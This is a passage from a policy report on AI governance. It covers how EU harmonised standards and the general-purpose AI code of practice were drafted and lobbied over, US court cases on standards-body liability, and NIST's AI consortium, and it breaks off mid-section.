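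The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) had already suggested common specifications as a way to improve democratic control, alongside more money for civil society experts. A 2025 thesis by Gornet also gives the idea some support. Gornet argued that standards bodies avoid hard choices about matters such as fairness by keeping their standards at a high level, which makes them too imprecise to turn principles into steps that a company can follow. If Gornet is right, the loan applicants' problem may be that engineers set no limit on bias, rather than the wrong one, and leave the decision to the bank.

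The Commission prefers the committee because it values standards that reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and civil society. It told the Ombudsman that it might use guidance to fill gaps caused by the delay. Any alternative must also be ready when the legal duties begin. If the Commission had started again in 2025 with an open consultation, it might well have finished no sooner than JTC 21.

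Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) is also wary of common specifications. Its paper *Common Specifications* recommends that harmonised standards remain the main way to show compliance and that the Commission use common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases. It warns that expanding their use before the EU revises its standardisation law could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. The AI Act similarly treats common specifications as a fallback. Yeung and Shaw want them to be the normal route for a class of subjects, which would probably require a change in the law.

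Under the proposal, the Commission would lead the drafting and then adopt the result, so the problem with A2 would extend to the whole institution. But Parliament can question commissioners, the Ombudsman can investigate them, and the EU's courts can annul what they adopt, while none of these bodies can hold JTC 21's experts directly to account. Companies would no doubt lobby the Commission instead of the committee, but the EU's register of lobbyists would make some of that visible.

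Yeung and Shaw's dividing line would be harder to apply than it looks, and they call for more work on the criteria. The main question in choosing between ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 was whether a company should manage risks to itself or to other people. But an official sorting requests by title could easily have left quality management to the standards bodies, because it sounds routine.

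## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Yeung and Shaw wanted the Commission to preside over the drafting of politically contested AI rules. The Commission had already tried something similar for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required their providers to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are those large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole.

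A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes it as a way to make compliance easier while outside bodies develop technical standards. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code. About a thousand participants could comment on the drafts but, unlike national delegations voting on JTC 21's drafts, could not vote them down.

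### How the experts wrote the code

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, ran the process. It called for participants on 30 July 2024 and held an opening meeting on 30 September. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined, including model providers, companies that build on their models, rights-holders, civil society groups and academics. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports nearly 400 approved organisations.

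The participants joined four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical ways to reduce risk, and governance. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had expressed interest. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the technical group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the governance group. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence, and regional and gender balance. The Commission's overview of the process does not explain how the office checked for conflicts of interest.

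The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Participants had two weeks to comment in writing and sent 354 submissions. The chairs published a second draft on 19 December, which left them about three weeks to deal with the comments. In their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they acknowledged that they had concentrated on clarifications and missing detail because time was short.

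A third draft followed on 11 March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. Participants had until 30 March to comment. The final code came out on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025).

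The chairs also met some groups separately. They briefed the AI Board, which represents the 27 member states, and a working group of the European Parliament. Model providers had dedicated workshops in every drafting round, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The Commission's reason for these workshops was that the code is mainly addressed to providers.

### How discrimination left the mandatory list

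The safety and security chapter sets out which risks every provider of an advanced model must assess. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among them. The second draft divided risks into systemic risks, which providers had to assess and reduce, and additional risks, which they could consider. Large-scale illegal discrimination stayed in the mandatory group, but many other threats to fundamental rights did not.

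The division gave companies something specific to lobby for. Google and Microsoft both sent papers to member states arguing that checking for discrimination risks should become optional, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they had used identical wording. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to the optional list. Providers would have to check for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

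The last condition could exclude some widespread harms. Suppose hundreds of recruitment firms build their software on one advanced model, which gives lower scores to CVs with foreign-sounding names. The harm could reach millions of applicants. But older and weaker models may have the same bias, so the model's provider could argue that the bias is unrelated to the new model's advanced capabilities. The recruitment firms would then have to find the problem themselves, without access to the training data. Civil society groups objected to shifting the assessment to firms that build on the models. Those firms' duties under the Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

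The chairs had a respectable legal argument available. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and a code should not add duties that legislators left out. However, the definition also includes negative effects on fundamental rights, so legislators evidently thought advanced models could threaten those rights on a large scale. When the European Commission announced the third draft, it attributed the improvements to stakeholder feedback but did not mention discrimination or identify whose feedback had prevailed.

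The investigators concluded that the two companies had got the change they wanted. The timing supports this conclusion, and the matching papers suggest that the companies coordinated or copied a common text. But the papers went to governments, and the published drafts do not show whether any government pressed the chairs to make the change. The chairs may also have found the legal argument persuasive on its own.

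Members of the European Parliament objected within weeks. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that they wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. They accused the drafters of narrowing a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed, and called this "dangerous" and "undemocratic".

The final text restored part of what the third draft had removed. Providers must consider five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, for which the code mentions non-discrimination as an example. They then decide which of these risks are systemic for their model. Only four risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider in the CV example would have to consider discrimination, but could still conclude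 that the risk did not need a full assessment.

No one clearly had the power to make the chairs defend either change. Participants could ask questions, but they had no right to an answer and could not reject the text. The Parliament's working group had met the chairs in December 2024, three months before the chairs moved discrimination in the draft, and the members who later protested wrote to the commissioner rather than to the chairs. The AI Office had appointed the chairs and could ask them anything, but it also needed them to finish. In Bovens's terms, the office was their main forum, and Parliament could hold them to account only through the Commission.

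### Complaints about access

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. This was true of the open meetings, but developers also had access to the workshops. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the organisations on the reported list of workshop invitees.

The other participants met the chairs in crowded online sessions. They submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the top ten, but sources told the investigators that it sometimes avoided controversial questions. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, so they responded to speakers with emojis.

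The European Commission had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with everyone. Its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) repeated the promise, but the investigators' sources said the minutes never arrived. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, also asked for a full list of individual participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

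By the end of March 2025, the Commission's timetable had reached a fourth round of workshops for providers. Civil society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft. A participant from Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Other groups stayed because they feared the code would be even weaker without them, although they worried that their presence would help legitimise it.

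Authors complained in particular about copyright. An earlier draft would have made companies carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others, but the third draft called only for reasonable efforts to get adequate information. Google and Microsoft had argued that the stricter version would reverse the burden of proof. Authors replied that they often cannot prove that a company used their books. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

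Pressure on the Commission continued outside the official meetings. Euronews reported that the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting came to an end.

The Commission and the AI Office did not answer the investigators' questions before the report came out in April. Their public defence was that providers would have to apply the code. The chairs added an interactive website, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came with FAQs and an explainer for newcomers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society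 at all.

Separate workshops with providers were reasonable, because developers know which tests they can run and may not want to discuss a security weakness in front of hundreds of strangers. But this does not explain why other participants had to wait until the end for a workshop, or why they did not receive redacted minutes. Much of the evidence about the meetings comes from critics, several of them anonymous, though the Commission's pages confirm the separate workshops and the promise of minutes.

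The two campaign groups also objected to the three consultants that supported the AI Office. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several large model providers. The third, the think tank CEPS, counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, so a careless or biased summary could have kept the drafters from seeing an objection.

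Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be problematic from a democratic point of view. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) also covered the complaint.

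### Who approved the code

The Act required the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether the code adequately covered providers' duties. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the Board approved the code in August 2025. The text had come out on 10 July, which gave the reviewers about three weeks before the duties began on 2 August.

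The AI Office and the Board could have found the code inadequate, and the Commission could then have written common rules. But companies would have had to begin complying without an approved code, and the Commission would have had to admit that ten months of work under its supervision had failed. The AI Office had appointed the code's authors and managed their timetable, so it was hardly impartial. The Board was more independent of the drafting, though its members had met the chairs repeatedly and had also received lobbying papers.

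Each company then had to decide whether to sign. Providers that sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, explains that companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove their compliance by other means, which may take more time and effort.

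Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign.

Companies could refuse to sign the code, which gave them influence that no other participant had. During the drafting, Meta's top lobbyist threatened not to sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" if the companies stayed out. The drafters therefore had a reason to keep the companies satisfied, whereas Reporters Without Borders could walk out without putting the code at risk. Nobody can tell whether Google would have signed the second draft, and Meta rejected even the softer final version.

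### The complaint about energy reporting

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, found a clause in the code that seemed to contradict the Act. The Act requires providers to document how much energy their models consume. Providers that do not know can base the figure on the computing resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. But the code excuses a provider from this requirement if it lacks critical information from the company that supplied its computing power or hardware, according to the Green Software Foundation.

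Providers can often make a rough estimate without that information. If a provider rents 10,000 chips for 100 days and each draws 0.7 kilowatts, the chips use 16.8 million kilowatt-hours. The provider may not know how much electricity the data centre uses for cooling and other overheads, but if these add between 10 and 50 per cent, the total is between about 18.5 and 25.2 million kilowatt-hours. Even a range this wide is much more useful to a regulator than a blank answer.

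*EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Lagodinsky asked the Commission in July 2025 to use its adequacy assessment to fix the problem. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman in October, arguing that the exemption violated the Act and made the duty unenforceable.

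The Commission's position would make its review much less useful, because it would have to either accept a faulty clause or reject the entire code. Few officials would reject three chapters over a line about electricity. With harmonised standards, by contrast, the Commission can restrict a citation to the parts that comply with the law. The Commission had a fair point that it did not write the code and should not quietly rewrite a text that others had negotiated, but it could have sent the clause back to the chairs or published an opinion approving the rest of the code.

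The European Ombudsman opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026). She asked the Commission to respond on energy, to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code, and to explain how it would decide whether to approve the code through an implementing act (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). An implementing act is a formal decision that would give the code general validity across the EU. Lagodinsky wanted one so that the code would apply uniformly.

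On 8 October 2026 the Ombudswoman announced that she had closed the case. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) gives the outcome in its title. As in her inquiry into JTC 21, she relied on encouragement, which cannot remove a clause from the code. An elected legislator had obtained a public explanation from the Commission, but more than a year after he first raised the problem, the exemption would remain unless somebody chose to revise the code.

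The Commission may make the exemption harder to use by other means. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has commissioned a study on how to measure AI's energy use, which could support a common reporting method under the Act. A provider with a standard formula for estimating consumption would have less excuse for leaving the figure out. The code also cannot override the Act, so the Commission could in principle pursue a signatory that used the exemption. That would be awkward, however, because the Commission approved the clause that the company followed.

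### Interpretation and enforcement since 2026

The thirteen experts finished their task when they delivered the code, and no standing committee has replaced them. Under the Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates revisions, particularly as standards emerge, so it can decide when to reopen the text and whom to invite. The Commission has since reused this design for a 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content. Six independent experts drafted that code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code*.

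The code's practical meaning can change without a revision. The AI Office and signatories meet in the Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to apply it. Digital-Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, which dealt with "marginal risk" clauses. Companies use these clauses to argue that a dangerous model adds little risk because similar models are already available. The AI Office said companies could rely on them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

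That was a restrictive reading, so a closed meeting with companies does not necessarily weaken the rules. The office also published a report of the meeting about two weeks later, which is better than how participants say the workshop minutes were handled. But civil society groups and rights-holders are not members of the taskforce, and they learn of an interpretation after the companies have discussed it.

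The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives detailed guidance on who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the relevant commitment, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist. It interprets the code much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, by examining the wording, context and purpose of each clause. This makes vague commitments easier to check but gives more influence to whoever writes the interpretation.

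On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered model security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

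Companies that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risk a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. These powers let the office check whether the code's less strict clauses work. For example, the code asks for independent evaluators but allows exceptions, including when a company cannot find a qualified one. If many companies reply that they could not find one, the office will have good grounds for reconsidering that exception.

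In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. That month the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones. The AI Office updated the forum on its enforcement work. The forum can advise the Commission on how to apply or revise the code, but the Commission does not have to follow its advice.

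## When American courts made a standards body pay

No European reviewer has made anyone pay for drafting a weak AI standard or code. The EU's courts can annul the Commission's citation of a standard, but they cannot hear a suit against CEN. The US Supreme Court went further in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), holding a standards body liable for its volunteers' actions. The body eventually paid $4.75 million.

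The case was about boilers, and Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrain competition. That law gives a rival company a strong legal remedy against a standards body, but it offers much less to people whom a weak safety standard fails to protect.

### A question with a planned answer

At the time of the case, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit society, had over 90,000 members and published more than 400 codes and standards. Volunteers from industry and government did much of the work. Its boiler code was advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. The code required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, because a boiler without enough water can explode.

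McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won over Brooklyn Union Gas, one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel. Without the delay, a momentary dip in the water level could have shut down a safe boiler.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and a sales executive from his company had dinner in Chicago with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, according to Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a case study for engineering students. Hardin worked for an insurer whose controlling shareholder bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. James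 then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and Hardin suggested changes. The letter went out under the sales executive's name and did not mention Hydrolevel.

An ASME employee routinely forwarded the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who thus answered a letter he had helped write. ASME let a chairman reply without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as "unofficial", but Hardin's answer went out on ASME's stationery with the employee's signature. In it, Hardin warned that a time delay left "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level.

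The code did not support such a broad warning. If the probe sits three centimetres above the lowest visible part of the glass and the water falls one centimetre a minute, a device that waits one minute cuts off the fuel with two centimetres to spare. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen now had a letter from ASME, and they told customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

### The inquiry that missed James's role

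Hydrolevel heard about the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. By the time the subcommittee discussed the complaint, James was its chairman. In June, ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the earlier answer and added a warning that James had suggested. Many customers still avoided Hydrolevel after this reply.

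In 1974 the *Wall Street Journal* described Hydrolevel's difficulties, and an ASME committee opened an investigation. The committee concluded that every ASME official had acted properly, but it never discovered that James had helped write the original question.

That came out in March 1975, when James testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within a few months. ASME's own investigators could have asked James the same questions months earlier, but they either did not think to or did not get a full answer.

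A government lawsuit had not prevented the abuse either. The Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against ASME in July 1970, and Hardin wrote his answer while it was pending. The suit ended in a consent judgment with no admission of wrongdoing, *United States v. American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1972).

### Why ASME was liable

ASME argued that it should not have to pay damages for the actions of two volunteers who had acted for their own employers and brought it no benefit. The trial judge largely agreed on the law. He told the jury to hold ASME liable only if it had approved the volunteers' conduct or if they had acted in its interests, and the jury still found ASME liable.

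The Supreme Court upheld the result on the broader ground of apparent authority. Under this doctrine, an organisation can be liable for the wrongs of people who appear to speak for it, because its reputation leads others to trust what they say. Hydrolevel's customers cared about Hardin's opinion mainly because they took it to be ASME's.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, also considered ASME's incentives. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it could best avoid liability by knowing as little as possible about its volunteers. Only ASME could change its procedures to make such abuse unlikely, and the threat of damages gave it a reason to do so.

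Justice Lewis Powell dissented, joined by two other justices. ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and Powell feared that it might stop answering them now that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to a heavy penalty. He also thought the wrong party bore the burden. McDonnell & Miller had settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000, while the trial court had ordered ASME to pay over $7 million.

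ASME's response mostly supports Blackmun. It kept answering inquiries, began to publish its interpretations, and later required at least five people to review each one before release. Powell was more persuasive on fairness, because the company that planned the scheme paid far less than the society it had deceived.

The original judgment was so large because American antitrust law triples a successful plaintiff's damages. The first jury awarded $3.3 million, and the judge subtracted the earlier settlements and tripled the rest. After an appeals court found the damages excessive, a second jury awarded $1.1 million, which tripling raised to $3.3 million. Legal fees of more than $4 million were also in dispute, and the parties settled for $4.75 million, according to the case study. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) gives $4.5 million. Either sum was more than a third of ASME's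 annual budget of about $12 million. The settlement came too late to save Hydrolevel, which had sold everything except the lawsuit for salvage value before the trial.

### Packing a vote on the electrical code

The steel industry used a different method to keep out a rival, without breaking the standards body's rules. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), another private organisation, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Around 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the NFPA to allow plastic too. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

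Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic conduit. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described the scheme in their *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. Allied alone paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, including employees and sales agents. The steel companies had 230 votes in total, according to the Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument (1988). Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390.

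Indian Head sued Allied, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million. But the trial judge threw out the verdict under *Noerr* immunity, a rule named after a 1961 case about railway companies. The rule lets companies jointly lobby the government for laws that hurt their competitors, because people have a constitutional right to petition the government. The judge considered the NFPA "akin to a legislature" because so many governments adopted the electrical code.

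An appeals court restored the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The NFPA had no official authority, and its members included companies with a financial reason to exclude competitors. A private association does not gain official authority just because a legislature copies its text. Allied also could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed the NFPA's rules, because rules that let interested companies buy a majority do not protect against bias.

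The ruling left companies plenty of room to influence standards. The two agencies thought it would generally be lawful to give a standards body accurate information about a competitor's safety problems. The Court also dealt only with the harm the standard itself did in the market, for example when insurers and inspectors relied on it. AI companies that vote for a weak standard on a private committee might not have the immunity they would still have if they asked Congress for a weak law.

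The NFPA paid nothing because Indian Head had dropped its claims against the association before the trial. The case is therefore a weaker example of holding a standards body to account, though the company that had gained did have to pay.

### Why these two companies could win

Hydrolevel and Indian Head each sold a product and could point to customers they had lost or never won, so a jury could put their losses in money. Each had enough at stake to pay lawyers for years, and the prospect of triple damages gave them more reason to sue. Both could sue without first persuading a regulator to act.

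They also had evidence that outsiders rarely see. James's Senate testimony revealed the plan, and the court record later included a 1973 recommendation by a McDonnell & Miller executive that the company keep him on. The executive credited much of the company's success to James's skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in its favour. Corporate Europe Observatory has never had comparable evidence about JTC 21.

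Finally, the defendants could pay. ASME had a budget and a reputation to protect. A new AI consortium might have little money of its own, in which case a plaintiff would have to seek damages from the companies behind it.

### Lower damages for open procedures

Congress reduced the risk for standards bodies with the *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*, giving reasons close to Powell's: these bodies have limited resources, do not gain from antitrust violations, and might cut back their work for fear of lawsuits. Courts must now judge their standards work under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits and harms to competition instead of condemning it automatically. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting a project owes only actual damages if it later loses a lawsuit over that project. On the second jury's figures, ASME would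 have owed $1.1 million instead of $3.3 million, before legal fees.

The Act does not protect the companies and people who take part in setting standards. Venable (2004), a law firm, reported significant criticism of this omission. But the omission is a sensible answer to Powell's complaint about fairness, because a company such as McDonnell & Miller would still face triple damages, while the society it misused would not.

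A body qualifies for the lower damages only if its procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. In practice, it must tell affected parties about the work, let them take part, consider their objections and prevent any one group from dominating.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that accredits standards bodies, has similar requirements. For safety standards, it usually considers a voting committee balanced if no single interest group, such as producers, holds more than a third of the seats. The hypothetical committee in which 14 of 20 experts worked for AI developers would fail this test. An accredited body must also offer an impartial appeal on procedural complaints. The complainant can then go to ANSI, which can withdraw its approval of a standard or a body's accreditation.

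These appeals mostly concern how a committee reached its decision. A consumer group could win if the committee ignored its objection to a weak test, but would probably lose if the committee considered the objection, answered it, however poorly, and voted it down. Balance on a committee also helps little if anyone who pays dues can vote later, as the steel companies showed.

### Who could sue over a weak AI standard?

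To win antitrust damages, a plaintiff must show a loss to its business or property that results from reduced competition. If the hypothetical committee dropped its fixed limit on dangerous capabilities and let each developer choose its own, a person harmed by a released model would have a real injury, but not one caused by reduced competition. A developer that kept the strict limit might lose sales, but the standard would still allow it to sell a safer model. A testing laboratory could perhaps sue if the committee excluded its method to favour a rival's. That suit would concern the laboratory's lost income, however, and might leave the limit as weak as before.

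A strict standard, by contrast, is likely to exclude some company's product, and that company can sue. Antitrust law therefore gives a cautious committee more reason to avoid strict requirements than weak ones, much as judicial review does in Europe.

Antitrust law sometimes applies to companies that agree to hold back safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution, and the case ended in a consent decree. But when farmers sought damages for crops they said smog had ruined, a federal appeals court held in 1973 that they had no standing, because they were not part of the market in which the carmakers had suppressed competition. People harmed by an unsafe AI model would face much the same difficulty if they sued its developers under antitrust law.

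Claimants might do better under the law of negligence. ASME warns in its training material that a standards body may face claims if it is slow to revise a standard after a new safety technology appears. Its example is *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks*, brought by a man who had contracted HIV from a blood transfusion. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in 1996 that the association, which set standards for blood banks, owed patients a duty of care. However, a California appeals court refused in 1999 to impose that duty on the same association. Many leading AI companies are based in California, so a negligence claim is far from certain to succeed.

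### The risk of agreeing on a strict limit

Fear of antitrust suits may also discourage AI companies from making any agreement on safety. If the six developers restored the fixed limit and promised one another not to release any model above it, a start-up with such a model could accuse them of forming a cartel to shut it out. Critics have already made that charge against the standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2004 Act would protect only the body through which the six companies acted, not the companies themselves.

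The developers could not easily defend themselves by saying that competition makes AI more dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers, which said it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint of trade by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

The legal risk is smaller for ordinary standards work. The Supreme Court noted in *Hydrolevel* that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety considerations. Congress thought standards bodies were unlikely to be liable in most cases, although the cost of a lawsuit can deter even a defendant who expects to win. A standard for measuring dangerous capabilities, which leaves each company to decide what to release, should carry much less legal risk than a joint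 promise to hold models back, but it also does less for safety.

If the developers want a binding limit, they can ask Congress for one. *Noerr* immunity protects a joint request, and a limit set by law would also apply to companies that never joined the committee.

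## The US standards agency and its AI consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Commerce Department, whereas ASME and the NFPA were private associations. It runs a consortium in which companies, universities and non-profit groups help develop ways to measure and test AI. NIST's leaders answer to Congress and the president, who can question them, cut their budget or replace them. These are stronger powers than anyone holds over JTC 21, but they also let a new government redirect the technical work, as the Trump administration did in 2025.

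### Voluntary guidance from a public agency

NIST dates from 1901 and keeps the country's official time. It also has a long record in data encryption and internet standards, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). It isn't a regulator, and companies are free to ignore its AI guidance. Its best-known guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a set of suggestions for identifying, measuring and reducing the risks of an organisation's AI systems.

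This guidance can still gain force in the same ways as a private standard. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's framework for generative AI. Federal purchasing is another route. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a partnership between NIST and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. The two agencies plan to write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt.

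Two groups at NIST do most of its work on AI safety. In November 2023, after President Biden issued an executive order on AI, NIST set up the AI Safety Institute, whose government staff test advanced models. It also invited outside organisations to join a consortium to support the institute. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026.

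### What the members sign

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 member organisations, and NIST later reported more than 280. The list NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has 190 entries. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement that year, so some of the missing organisations may have refused and others may not have finished the paperwork.

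Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI belong to the consortium, along with banks, defence contractors and dozens of universities. Civil society members include the Center for Democracy and Technology and the National Fair Housing Alliance, but no trade union is a member. NIST accepts qualified applicants on a first-come, first-served basis, whereas a committee accredited by ANSI has to balance the interests of its members.

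Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share research. In its founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked members to contribute technical expertise, along with models, data or products. They could also offer infrastructure or space for visiting researchers.

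Since May 2026 the consortium has had six task groups, on subjects such as evaluation methods, documentation, and chemical and biological security. One group prepares "zero drafts", early versions of standards for private standards bodies to develop further. These drafts could be influential because whoever brings the first text has an advantage, as in JTC 21.

NIST promised in 2023 that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

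The members can't easily fill that gap. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amended agreement limits what they may say publicly about the consortium to a short approved statement. They must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance, and may repost news about NIST's AI work only if NIST published it first. Some restriction is reasonable, since a company might otherwise advertise its membership as a government endorsement, but the rule covers far more than advertising. A charity that believed a task group had dropped a necessary test under pressure from a developer would need NIST's permission to say so.

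### Do the open-meeting rules apply?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice. Such a group needs a charter and a fairly balanced membership. It must announce its meetings, open most of them to the public and keep detailed minutes.

The consortium probably falls outside the Act. NIST founded it under the law on research agreements and did not mention the Act in the founding notice. Members carry out research together, and federal rules exempt meetings where an agency seeks advice from individual participants rather than from the group.

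No court seems to have ruled on the question, but a challenger would have some basis for an argument. NIST made the consortium responsible for developing guidelines and best practices. These could count as advice if a task group agreed on a text and NIST adopted it.

The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the president, does have to follow the Act. In its *Recommendation* (2023), the committee urged the United States to lead in measuring AI's effects on society, including on marginalised communities. Anyone could read that advice and object to it. Consortium members may have more influence over the details of a test, but the public sees much less of what they propose.

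### Who can question NIST

Even without open meetings, several forums can examine NIST's work on AI:

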